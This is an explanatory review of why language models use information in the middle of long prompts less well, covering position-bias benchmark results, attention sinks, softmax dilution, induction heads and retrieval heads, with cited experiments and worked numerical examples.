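# Attention sinks and failed induction heads as explanations of information lost from the middle of long prompts

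## The loss of mid-prompt information, and the parts of a transformer involved

How well a large language model uses a fact in its prompt, the text that a user or program gives it, can depend on where the fact appears. Researchers call this dependence position bias. In the best-known form, called lost in the middle, the model uses information in the middle of a long prompt less well than information at the start or end. Many groups have measured this effect since 2023, and several have looked for its cause inside the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. One proposed explanation combines two features of attention, the operation that moves information from one part of a text to another within a transformer.

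### One fact, moved through a prompt

Suppose a researcher asks a model who won the first Nobel Prize in physics and gives it twenty short Wikipedia passages, only the first of which names Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen. The researcher then moves that passage to tenth place, changes nothing else, and asks again. Both prompts have the same content, so a difference in accuracy over many questions has to come from position.

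In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) ran this test on 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google. For each question, they took one paragraph that contained the answer and used a search system to add distractors, which are passages on the same subject without the answer. A response counted as correct if it contained any of the accepted answers. The table gives each model's accuracy, in per cent, with twenty passages, with no passages, and with the answer passage alone.

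| Model | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | No passages | Answer passage alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 56.1 | 88.3 |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 48.3 | 76.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 31.5 | 81.9 |
| LongChat-13B (16K) | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 35.0 | 83.4 |

In the best-known example, GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell 22 points between the first and tenth positions, and at its lowest it was worse than with no passages. Psychologists call a plot of accuracy against position a serial position curve. For this model the curve is U-shaped, with an advantage at the start (primacy) and a smaller one at the end (recency).

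The other rows are less regular. LongChat's accuracy is lowest when the answer is in the fifteenth passage and recovers only 2.5 points by the end, so its curve mostly shows a primacy effect. Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct have dips of about four points. MPT's accuracy falls much further, from 81.9% with the answer passage alone to 56.3% with that passage in the best of twenty positions, so most of its loss from the long prompt occurs at every position. An explanation of why long prompts hurt recall in general could therefore be right without explaining the dip.

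Answering a question from passages takes several skills, so Liu and colleagues also built a task that tests little besides lookup. The prompt holds 75, 140 or 300 key-value pairs of random identifiers, and the model has to return the value for a given key. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect at every length. GPT-3.5-Turbo and MPT-30B-Instruct did worst on pairs in the middle of the list, with accuracy as low as 45.6% at the worst position. Because the identifiers have no meaning, these errors cannot come from misunderstanding the text.

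Two simple explanations for the U-shaped curve failed in follow-up tests. The first was that models expect search results in order of relevance and so trust the early ones more, but the curve remained when the team shuffled the distractors and told the model that the order was random. The second was that instruction tuning teaches models to favour the start of a prompt, where instructions usually appear. MPT-30B had the curve even before instruction tuning, with a gap of nearly 10 points between the best and worst positions, compared with about 4 afterwards. The curve did vary with model size among the Llama-2 models. Those with 13 and 70 billion parameters showed both primacy and recency bias, while the 7-billion model showed almost only recency bias.

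### How large the effect is now

The effect has shrunk on the twenty-passage test that made it famous. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the test on another dataset, with 500 questions per language. In English, the gap between the best and worst of five positions ranged from 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model, down to 2.1 for GPT-5.2. DeepSeek-V4, with 1.6 trillion parameters, had a gap of 2.7 points in English and 6.2 in Arabic. Some of this is noise, because the best of five measurements minus the worst can never be negative, so even a model unaffected by position would show a small gap. The gap alone also does not identify the worst position, which need not be the middle. Across their tests, Li and colleagues also found that position has almost no effect on models that reason at length before answering.

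Large losses return under harder conditions. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a school-level maths problem in filler text and compared accuracy with the problem in the middle and at the end. When the filler was 64,000 tokens of other maths problems with worked solutions (a token is a word or a piece of one), MiMo-v2-Flash fell from 96% at the end to 8% in the middle. Its successor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, fell from 100% to 68%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1 stayed within 4 points. When the filler problems had no solutions, all four newer models dropped by 16 to 56 points, depending on model and length.

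These results are striking, but they measure something slightly different from the lost-in-the-middle effect. Zhang and colleagues moved the whole task rather than a fact needed for it, and similar problems around the target may make it harder for a model to identify which one to solve. When the target problem was in the middle, 76% of the five older models' wrong answers matched the answer to a filler problem, compared with 22% when it was at the end. The study did not test the target problem at the start, so it cannot show a U-shaped accuracy curve, and each accuracy figure is based on 50 problems.

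Gabín, Perez and Parapar (2026), in *Lost in the Evidence?*, retested the published effects of passage order on current models and found that the choice of questions is a major source of variance. A small set of questions can hide an effect of order or exaggerate it, so they drew repeated samples to find how many questions give a stable trend. They also tested prompts whose passages were picked by a real search system, sometimes badly. The effect of order in these prompts depended strongly on the quality of the search and on the model, so results from a controlled experiment with exactly one good passage do not always carry over to real searches.

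Length changes the shape as well as the size of the effect. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, measured prompt length as a fraction of the context window, the most text that a model can take in at once. They tested six open models with windows from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, placed the relevant text first, in the middle or last, and defined three quantities from the accuracies:

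- primacy = accuracy(first) − accuracy(middle)
- recency = accuracy(last) − accuracy(middle)
- middle dip = primacy + recency if both are positive, and zero otherwise

The dip was strongest in prompts that filled up to half of the context window. In longer prompts, recency held roughly level while primacy fell steeply, and on simple lookup questions primacy turned negative, meaning accuracy was worse at the start than in the middle. Accuracy in these prompts rose towards the end instead of dipping in the middle. The benchmark *HELMET* (2024) had found much the same in prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, where models often recalled the middle better than the start. This helps explain why early studies that used prompts of a few thousand tokens found a U-shaped accuracy curve, while some later ones that used about 100,000 did not.

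*Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered simple factual questions with high accuracy wherever the fact appeared, including at the start, even when the document nearly filled its context window. Training probably accounts for part of the difference between models. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) reports that the base model Hunyuan-A13B was weakest on facts between 30% and 80% of the way through prompts of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, and that further training on long texts reduced this weakness.

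The effect of position varies by task. In the multilingual benchmark *MGAL* (2026), accuracy was lowest in the middle when models had to find a word or a paragraph, but most models did best in the middle when they had to fit a missing sentence into a text. *Lost at the End* (2026) tested image questions with ten passages and found 45.2% accuracy when the useful passage came first, 32.3% when it was in the middle and 28.6% when it came last, which is primacy without recency. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) detected no effect of a rule's position, though it could have missed a small one.

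GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4 seem to be about the newest models with published tests by position, and nothing comparable appears to exist for GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4. Developers' announcements help little. Zhang and colleagues checked the main result tables of four flagship releases and found none of the seven families of long-context benchmark they were tracking.

### How a transformer moves information

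Suppose the prompt is "Ana: red. Ben: blue. Ana:" and the right continuation is "red". If each word and punctuation mark is one token, "red" is the third token and the final colon is the tenth. The model predicts the next token at the final colon, so it has to carry information about "red" from position 3 to position 10.

A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, called its representation, and passes the representations through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. A head computes a query, a key and a value from each token's representation. The query describes the information to look for, the key describes what the token contains, and the value is the information the head can pass on. To update the tenth token, the head compares that token's query with the keys of the first ten tokens and gives better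 matches higher scores.

A function called softmax then turns the scores into attention weights. If token j has score sⱼ, its weight is

wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

where n is the number of tokens that the head can draw on. The weights always add up to one. The head's output is the average of the values, with each value counting in proportion to its weight.

If "red" scores 2 and the other nine tokens score 0, "red" gets a weight of 0.45 and each of the others gets 0.06. If the first token then scores 4, for reasons unrelated to its meaning, it gets 0.78 of the total weight and "red" drops to 0.11, even though the score of "red" hasn't changed. A token like this, usually the first in the prompt, is called an attention sink, and a head with nothing useful to retrieve can put its weight there. The sink reduces the weight of every other token by the same factor, wherever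 the token is in the prompt, so it is hard to explain a dip in the middle with a sink alone.

Length has a similar effect. With no sink but 1,000 tokens in the prompt, a score of 2 for "red" against 0 for the rest gives "red" a weight of only 0.007. This is called attention dilution, because more tokens share the same fixed total. A sharper match can overcome it. A score of 8 in the same prompt would bring the weight of "red" back to 0.75. Whether a relevant token gets too little weight in a long prompt therefore depends on how well the head's queries and keys distinguish it from the other tokens.

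Most language models also have a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The first token is therefore visible to every later one, while the last is visible only to itself. When the question comes after the passages, the mask also makes the model process the passages without access to the question. Liu and colleagues tested how much this matters by putting the question both before and after the data. Every model became nearly perfect on the lookup task with random identifiers, but the accuracy curves for the question-answering task hardly changed.

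They also tested two models of an older design, in which a separate encoder processes the input without a causal mask. Flan-UL2's score differed by only 1.9 points between the best and worst positions on prompts within the length it was trained on. On longer prompts its score also dipped in the middle, so the mask cannot be the whole cause.

A residual connection carries each token's representation past the layer unchanged, and the model adds the layer's output to it. In the example, the third token goes on representing "red" through the stack while heads add context, such as the fact that "Ana" came shortly before. A token's own content always has this direct route, but information from any other token has to arrive through attention.

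Scores that depended only on content would be the same for a match 5 tokens back and a match 5,000 tokens back. Positional encoding gives the model information about order. The most common kind, rotary encoding, groups the numbers in each query and key into pairs. Each pair can be pictured as an arrow on a flat surface, which is turned by an angle proportional to the token's position. If a pair turns by 10 degrees per token, the query at position 10 has turned by 100 degrees and the key at position 3 by 30. The difference, 70 degrees, would be the same for positions 110 and 103, so position affects the score only through the distance between the two tokens. Different pairs turn at different speeds, which lets heads respond differently to near and far tokens. Another scheme, ALiBi, reduces the score by an amount that grows with distance. Among the models in the table above, MPT-30B-Instruct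 uses ALiBi and LongChat-13B uses a form of rotary encoding, and neither had a flat curve.

### The two-part explanation, and three ways to lose a fact

In the explanation that combines attention sinks and induction heads, a model keeps facts from the two ends of a prompt but loses those in the middle for two reasons. First, the opening tokens absorb a large share of the attention, leaving less for the passages that hold the content. Second, the model relies on induction heads for copying. These heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to whatever followed it, but they fail to retrieve information from the middle of the prompt.

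A wrong answer can arise in at least three ways, and the explanation does not cover all of them. First, in the Röntgen example, the passage might say "he received the first prize" and the model might never link "he" to the name while processing the passage. The fact would then never be stored in the representations, so no later head could find it there. Second, the model might make the link, but the heads at the end of the prompt might give the passage too little weight to retrieve the fact. Third, the heads might retrieve the name, but the model might still output a rival, such as a physicist from another passage or one it learned about in training.

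A failing induction head belongs to the second case. An attention sink could contribute to both cases, because heads put attention on the first token while the model processes the passages and when it answers.

Veseli and colleagues have the most direct behavioural evidence on the third case. They paired each reasoning question with a lookup question about a fact that the reasoning needed. When a model got the lookup wrong, its reasoning accuracy dropped clearly for information in the middle. Accuracy varied much less with position when the lookup was right, and for Mistral-Small-24B it was nearly constant. Most of the position bias in reasoning therefore seems to arise before the model starts to work with the fact. This separation is rough because the lookup questions had only two possible answers, so a model that guessed would be right about half the time. The test also can't distinguish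 the first two cases, because a model that never stored a fact and a model that failed to fetch it give the same wrong answer.

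## How attention sinks form and what they do

A head's attention weights add up to one, so it has to put them somewhere even when the text holds nothing it can use. For example, a head that matches pronouns to the nouns they refer to has nothing to match at the word "and". If it spread its weight evenly, it would add an average of the whole prompt, which is mostly noise, to the representation of "and". In trained models, such heads usually put most of their weight on the first token instead, which acts as a sink. Whether the sink makes facts harder to retrieve depends on where the weight would otherwise have gone.

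### Removing the first tokens

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They were looking for a way to run chatbots for days, which is too long to keep the keys and values of every past token in memory. They first tried keeping only the latest 1,024 tokens, deleting older ones as new text arrived. With Llama-2-13B reading a book of 65,000 tokens, this gave a perplexity of 5,158, which means the model had stopped working. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between. When they kept the first four tokens of the book plus the latest 1,020, perplexity was 5.40.

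The content of those four tokens hardly mattered, since perplexity was 5.60 when four line breaks replaced them. Models differed in how much they depended on the first tokens. Without them, perplexity rose from about 12 to 18 in Falcon-7B and from about 12 to 22 in Pythia-12B, but from under 10 to 3,360 in Llama-2-7B.

The softmax formula explains the damage. In the earlier ten-token example, "red" had a weight of 0.11 with the sink present. Deleting the first token raises that weight to 0.48 and increases the other tokens' weights by the same factor of about 4.5, even though their scores stay the same. The head then mixes in far more of the remaining text than it did in training. This happens in many heads and layers at once.

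In this experiment, the model keeps only four old tokens and 1,020 recent ones. The middle of the book is no longer in memory, so no head can retrieve anything from it. The low perplexity means only that the model can continue the recent text fluently, and it is not evidence about long-range memory, although it is sometimes read that way.

Xiao and colleagues suggest that the sink forms at the start because the causal mask would prevent earlier tokens from attending to a sink anywhere else. The mask may also produce primacy by itself.

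### Measuring a sink

A head can favour the first token slightly or almost exclusively, so researchers need a rule for what counts. Most use the one from Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. For one head and a text of T tokens, they average the weight on token k over all the tokens that can see it:

αₖ = [A(k, k) + A(k+1, k) + … + A(T, k)] / (T − k + 1)

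Here A(i, k) is the weight that token i gives to token k. The head has a sink at token k if αₖ is above a threshold, usually 0.3. The sink rate of a model is the percentage of its heads that have a sink at the first token.

For example, a model with two heads might process a text of four tokens. In head A, the four tokens give the first token weights of 1, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, which average 0.7. In head B, the weights are 1, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.03, which average 0.29. Only head A passes the threshold, so the sink rate is 50%. Sink mass is the average share of attention that goes to the first token, which here is about 0.5, the mean of 0.7 and 0.29. Head B almost passes even though its later tokens give the first one little weight, because the first token can attend only to itself and so always gives itself a weight of 1, which raises the average considerably in a short text.

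Sink rate, the share of heads whose attention to the first token passes a threshold, is easy to confuse with sink mass, the share of attention that the first token receives. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) states in its introduction that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B goes to the first token. That figure is based on a sink rate, with 78% of the heads passing a stricter threshold of 0.8. Those heads alone imply a sink mass of at least 0.63, which is still very high.

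Sinks are nearly universal by Gu and colleagues' measure. In Llama-3-8B, 99% of heads had one on ordinary text and 91% had one on random tokens. Even a model with 14 million parameters had them, and instruction tuning made little difference. The sink disappeared from the Llama and Mistral models when the text was a single token repeated, because every position then has the same representation as the first, so attention spreads across them all.

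These figures come from texts of 64 tokens, and Gu and colleagues found that the sink rate tends to fall as texts get longer. Several of the studies below also used texts of 40 to 64 tokens. They are good evidence of how sinks arise, but we can't infer from their numbers how much attention the first token gets in a prompt of 10,000 tokens.

### One implementation, step by step

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the sink to specific parts of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and 12 layers. In this model, a head makes a query by multiplying the token's representation by a learned matrix and adding a fixed vector, the query bias. The bias is the same for every token. As a result, part of the score that one token gives another depends only on the token receiving the attention:

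Δⱼ = (query bias) · (representation of token j × key matrix)

If Δ is large for the first token, every later token will attend to it, whatever the later token contains. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that it is large, for the following reasons:

1. GPT-2 has a learned vector for each position, which it adds to the representation of the token there. (This is an older scheme than rotary encoding.)
2. The feed-forward network in the first layer, which processes each token separately, transforms the vector for position 1. Three of the resulting numbers are enormous, each more than 15 standard deviations from the average. Researchers call such outliers massive activations. The residual connection carries them to later layers.
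3. In most later layers, the key matrix turns those three numbers into a key that points in nearly the same direction as the query bias. The position signals of other tokens produce keys that point away from it.
4. The query bias therefore matches the first token's key far better than any other, and the first token gets a high score from everywhere.

To test whether these parts cause the sink, the team changed them one at a time while the model read 300 texts of 40 tokens each. The table gives the sink mass after each change, counting only attention from the second half of each text and excluding the first three layers and the last layer.

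| Change to the model | Sink mass |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the query bias to zero | 0.251 |
| Give the first token the position vector of the second | 0.017 |
| Swap the transformed position signals of tokens 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
| Swap the untransformed position vectors at the same point | 0.557 |
| Set the first token's own embedding to zero | 0.561 |
| Skip all feed-forward networks | 0.283 |
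| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 |
| Zero the three key-matrix columns that read the massive activations | 0.367 |
| Zero three random key-matrix columns | 0.563 |

The controls make this account convincing. Erasing the first token's identity has no effect, while changing its position signal nearly eliminates the sink. Swapping the position signals has an effect only if they have already passed through the feed-forward network. The account is incomplete, though, because almost half of the sink remains without the query bias and about two thirds remains without the three columns. Ran-Milo and colleagues also measured only attention, so the experiment cannot show whether GPT-2 retrieves facts better or worse with a weaker sink.

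### Other routes to the same pattern

No single part of this circuit is necessary for a sink. Many newer models have sinks but no query bias. Other researchers have found sinks in transformers without feed-forward networks, and Gu and colleagues found them in small models without positional encoding, at a sink rate of 20% compared with 18% for rotary encoding. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that training produces sinks using whatever components the architecture has. If so, a change that removes the sink from one model may do nothing in another, and a model trained with a changed design may form a sink by other means.

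Two studies of rotary models point to a more general explanation, that the first token can attend only to itself. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, first tested whether the rotary encoding distinguishes the first token. In five models, they gave its key the rotation of a random later position, and the sink rate barely fell in any of them. Then they forced the 16th token to attend only to itself, as the first token must. In Llama-3.2-3B, this raised the share of heads with a sink at that token from 0.1% to 74%. It also produced sinks in Llama-2-7B, Qwen2-7B and Pythia-1B, but in Mistral-7B the share rose only from 4% to 15%.

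The reason seems to be that averaging shortens vectors. If the values that a head averages point in different directions, they partly cancel. The output at the first token is a single value, so nothing cancels. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, put this into a simple model. Suppose that every value has length 1 and makes the same angle with some shared direction, and that c is the cosine of this angle. If a head gives the tokens weights p₁, p₂ and so on, the expected squared length of its output is

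c² + (1 − c²)(p₁² + p₂² + …)

With c² = 0.5, the output has length 1 for a token that attends only to itself, 0.79 for one that attends equally to four tokens, and 0.71 for one that attends equally to 64. The length also declines in real models. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the average fell from 0.87 at the first token to 0.59 at a token 64 places later. The feed-forward networks then amplify this small difference into massive activations that point in the same direction for every prompt, which takes two layers in the Llama models.

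Many models also place a special start token before every text, which gives the heads a second way to detect the beginning. When Peng and colleagues removed it from Llama-3.1-8B, only the first two layers lost their sinks. In Mistral-7B, removing it cut the sink rate from 87% to 2%. The source of the sink therefore differs even among rotary models, so deleting the start token affects sinks much more in some models than in others.

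The layer where a sink appears can also vary with the prompt. In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) compared prompts at the same layer of the same model and found that the pattern of variation among token representations changes two to three layers before the sink forms. Editing this pattern weakened the sinks in later layers of Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1 but strengthened them in GPT-OSS.

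### When sinks appear in training

Sinks form during training. Gu and colleagues trained small Llama-style models (about 60 million parameters) for 20,000 steps and saw sinks emerge between steps 1,000 and 2,000. A lower learning rate delayed them, and with too little training data they never appeared. When the team replaced the first two tokens of every training text with random ones, the sink moved to the second token.

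Larger models take longer to form attention sinks. Peng and colleagues trained models of about a billion parameters and found that, with a start token, the sink rate was 36% after 20 billion training tokens and 77% after 100 billion. Without a start token, it rose from 10% to 80% over the same period.

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) uses saved checkpoints of three models of about the same size to compare when sinks and induction heads form. In OLMo-1B, induction heads were present after 23 billion tokens, but more than half of all heads had sinks only by 264 billion. The figures for OLMoE were 20 billion and 419 billion. In Pythia-1B, induction heads and the first sinks both appeared by 6 billion tokens, and the available checkpoints are too far apart to show which came first. Each model was trained only once, so the exact timings may be partly due to chance. Still, sinks and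 induction heads seem to develop separately, and a model can learn to copy long before most of its heads have sinks. Both are part of the proposed explanation for lost in the middle.

Xu also found no sinks in the first two layers of any model at any checkpoint, which fits Peng and colleagues' circuit, since it needs two layers. Once a head became a sink, it stayed one, whereas heads gained and lost induction behavior during training. Three early induction heads in Pythia-1B later turned into sinks. Disabling them cut accuracy on a copying test by 10 points when they first formed as induction heads, but made no measurable difference by the end of training.

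### A resting place for inactive heads

The most common view is that sinks let an attention head do nothing. This works because the first token's value vector is usually tiny. If a head gives 0.95 of its weight to that token, only the remaining 0.05 adds much to the current token's representation.

Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, reproduced this in a one-layer transformer with one head. They trained it on sequences in which most tokens could be predicted from the preceding token alone, but after any of three trigger tokens, the correct next token was a copy of the one before the trigger. The head learned to attend to that earlier token at triggers, where they call it active, and to the start token everywhere else, where they call it dormant. The feed-forward network handled the ordinary predictions, so the head was not needed for them.

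The team also explained why training produces this pattern. When a head has no useful output to add, training shrinks the value at the start token, which makes that token a better place to put unused attention. More attention then flows there, which increases the pressure to shrink the value further. In the toy model, replacing softmax with a function whose weights need not add up to one removed the sink.

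Some attention heads in large models are active only on certain inputs. Guo and colleagues found a head in Llama-2-7B that is active on computer code from GitHub and dormant on Wikipedia articles. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start token, which has the smallest value vector in the text.

If sinks exist so that heads can do nothing, a model that gives heads another way to do nothing shouldn't need them. Gu and colleagues tested this by giving each head an extra slot with a learned key and a value fixed at zero, so the slot could not carry any information. 73% of heads used the slot as a sink, and none still had a sink at the first token. The model predicted text as well as before. Sinks also failed to form when the team replaced softmax with sigmoid weights, which need not add up to one.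 In models with a billion parameters, this change lowered the sink rate from 45% to 2% but made predictions slightly worse. Gated attention, which lets a head scale its output down to zero, has much the same effect on sinks.

This evidence is strong, but it does not follow that every head with a sink is idle.

In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether suspected heads were inactive by setting their outputs to zero while 14 models answered multiple-choice questions. On average, they could zero out more than 12% of heads at a time and keep accuracy within one percentage point. The best way to find such heads was to measure the size of their output. Measuring only attention to the first token missed more than 7% of heads that were in fact inactive.

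This 12% is much lower than the sink rates above. The two measurements used different texts and criteria, but if nearly every head in Llama-3-8B has a sink and only a minority can be switched off safely, many heads with sinks must do useful work. A head can pass the 0.3 threshold and still direct most of its attention to content, or it can be inactive at most tokens and attend to content at a few.

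### A brake on mixing

Barbero and colleagues look at the whole network instead of a single head. Each attention layer mixes information between tokens, and too much mixing over many layers makes the tokens' representations hard to tell apart. They call this over-mixing and argue that sinks slow it down.

One mathematical argument bounds how much a change to one token can affect another by the last layer. The bound adds up all the paths between the two tokens, and each path contributes the product of the attention weights along it. A path through three layers with a weight of 0.5 at each contributes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.125. If a sink halves every weight, the same path contributes about 0.016, one eighth as much. A moderate sink in each layer can therefore have a large effect in a deep network.

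To see this in a real model, the team changed one word in a text, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked the effect through Gemma 7B. The change spread much further when they removed the start token, which fits the theory, but removing the token can also break a model in other ways. In small models that the team had always trained with a start token, removing it raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

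The theory also predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts, and both predictions held. The share of heads above the 0.8 threshold rose from 46% in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to 73% and 78% in the two larger versions. In small models trained from scratch, sinks were almost absent with training texts of 128 tokens and common with 2,048. The resting-place view could also explain these results, since a larger model may have more specialised heads that are idle more of the time. The two views are compatible, because resting heads slow the mixing.

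*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes a third interpretation, in which the model stores information at a sink and retrieves it later. This could apply to sinks in the middle of a text, but a sink at the first token cannot store facts from later in the prompt, because the causal mask prevents it from receiving information from later tokens.

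### Whether sinks take attention from content

Whether sinks hold attention that a head has no use for or limit how much information gets blended, it doesn't follow that removing one would help a model find a fact. If sinks only hold unused attention, they take none away from content. Removing the sink from an idle head would spread its weight over the whole prompt, without particularly favoring the passage with the answer. If sinks limit blending, some of their attention would otherwise have gone to content, but as part of a general blending that makes individual facts harder to separate.

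A sink can still do harm, depending on how well the relevant token matches the query. If the first token of a 1,000-token prompt scores 8.3 and all the others are irrelevant and score 0, the head gives the first token 0.8 of its attention weight. For a prompt with one relevant token, the table compares this head with one in which the first token also scores 0.

| Score of the relevant token | Its weight without a sink | Its weight with a sink |
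|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| 12 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

A strong match keeps almost all its weight despite the sink, while a weak one loses most of it. Within any one prompt, the sink still reduces every other token's weight by the same factor. But if a fact matches less well when it is in the middle, for instance because of the positional encoding, the sink could increase the resulting loss, though it would not be the original cause.

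In models that process images as well as text, some image tokens also act as sinks. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports that when one of these sinks was removed in models with full attention, its attention moved to the sink in the text rather than to the part of the image the question was about, and the answers stayed nearly the same. This is evidence against the idea that sinks take attention that content would otherwise receive, although the test left another sink available and did not involve long prompts.

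Sink mass averaged over all of a model's heads is a poor indicator of whether the model has lost a fact, because most of it may come from heads that had nothing to retrieve. It is more useful to measure how much attention the heads that retrieve facts give to the first token when the model produces the answer, and whether that amount changes when the fact is moved to the middle of the prompt.

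## How induction heads copy from a prompt, and how the copying could fail

Researchers understand induction heads better than any other attention heads that copy text from a prompt into an answer, because they have traced how induction heads work inside small transformers. If a text contains "A B" and later another "A", an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "B" next.

### Two heads that copy together

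At the second A, a head can easily find the first A, because the two tokens are alike. But the head needs B, and B itself does not resemble A. Two heads in different layers solve this problem:

1. A previous-token head, in an earlier layer, attends from each token to the one just before it and copies that token's identity. B's representation now carries a mark that amounts to "preceded by A".
2. At the second A, the induction head forms a query that matches this mark, so B gets a high score.
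3. The induction head copies B's value into the representation of the second A, which raises the probability of B as the next token.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes this circuit. It needs at least two layers because the induction head uses the previous-token head's output. It works for any A and B, including pairs that never appeared together in training. The paper also reports signs of another mechanism in GPT-2, in which an earlier head copies the position of the first A and the induction head attends to the position after it.

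Only the induction head has to attend to distant tokens. The previous-token head always attends one token back, so it should mark B equally well in the middle of a prompt and at the ends. If this circuit fails to copy facts from the middle, the likely reason is that the induction head gives B too low a score, or that other tokens receive too much of the attention weight.

In the earlier example, "Ana: red. Ben: blue. Ana:", the head has to match "Ana:" as a whole. The current token is a colon, and a colon came before both "red" and "blue", so a head that matched only the colon would split its weight between the two colons. Olsson and colleagues describe more complex versions of the circuit that can match on more than the preceding token.

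To find induction heads, researchers show a model a list of N random tokens twice in a row. A head's induction score is the average weight that it puts on the correct token during the second copy:

I = [A(N+1, 2) + A(N+2, 3) + … + A(2N−1, N)] / (N − 1)

Here A(i, k) is again the weight that token i gives to token k. If the list is "A B C D E", the sixth token is the second A, and the formula counts the weight that A gives to the second token, B. A perfect induction head would score 1.

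In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) computed this score with a list of 1,000 tokens for models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The average over a model's heads ranged from 0.26 in Qwen2.5-7B to 0.54 in the base Mistral-7B, and most heads in a model had similar scores. These averages are surprisingly high for models that usually put most of their attention on the first token. A repeated list may activate many heads that are dormant on ordinary text.

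In this test, the correct token is always 999 tokens back. A high score therefore doesn't show that a head can copy from 50,000 tokens back, or that it copies equally well from every part of a prompt.

### Evidence that models rely on induction heads

Olsson and colleagues wanted to explain why a model's predictions improve as it reads more of a text, which they call in-context learning. They measured the improvement by comparing the prediction loss at the 50th and 500th tokens in 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters.

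Every model with more than one layer improved abruptly early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and formed its induction heads in the same period. Before the change, the loss was less than 0.15 lower at the 500th token than at the 50th. Afterwards it was about 0.4 lower, so the model typically gave the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. Models with one layer formed no induction heads and improved little.

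The shared timing might instead arise because models learn at that point to combine heads across layers in general, which would make other mechanisms possible too. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that each token's key could include part of the previous token's key, which allows a single layer to form an induction head. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than before.

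They also removed heads from small trained models. In models made only of attention layers, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. They did not do this for their largest models, where the evidence is mostly correlational. All of the evidence comes from texts of about 500 tokens, and the measure does not track where in the text the useful information was. The results are strong evidence that induction heads exist and help small models, but the experiments did not test whether these heads fail in the middle of a long prompt.

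Some induction heads in the 13-billion-parameter model did more than copy exact repeats. One matched words across English, French and German. Another worked on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depended on the categories of the two words. At the colon, it gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines with the same combination of categories as the current line.

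### Retrieval heads

Most questions do not repeat the words that come just before the answer in the text. If a passage reads "The first prize went to Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the prompt ends with "Who won the first Nobel Prize in physics? Answer:", no earlier colon is followed by "Wilhelm", so a head that retrieves the name has to match on meaning.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for such heads with a needle-in-a-haystack test. They hid a sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park in a long, unrelated text and asked for the best thing to do in San Francisco. A head counts as copying a token if it gives its highest weight to that token in the hidden sentence just as the model outputs the same token. The retrieval score is

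number of tokens in the hidden sentence that the head copies / number of tokens in that sentence

The team averaged this score over about 600 tests per model, with prompts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and the sentence at ten depths. They called a head a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1. Only 3% to 6% of heads qualified, while 45% to 73% never copied anything. Models that were trained further on long texts used almost the same heads as their base models. Because the score is an average over depths, it cannot show whether a head works less well in the middle.

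Ablations confirmed that models need these heads. In the published version of the paper, Wu and colleagues (2025) report that a long-context Llama-2-7B scored 63.6% on the hidden-sentence test without its top 20 retrieval heads, compared with 94.7% without 20 random heads. Removing 50 retrieval heads lowered accuracy below 50% in all three models they tested.

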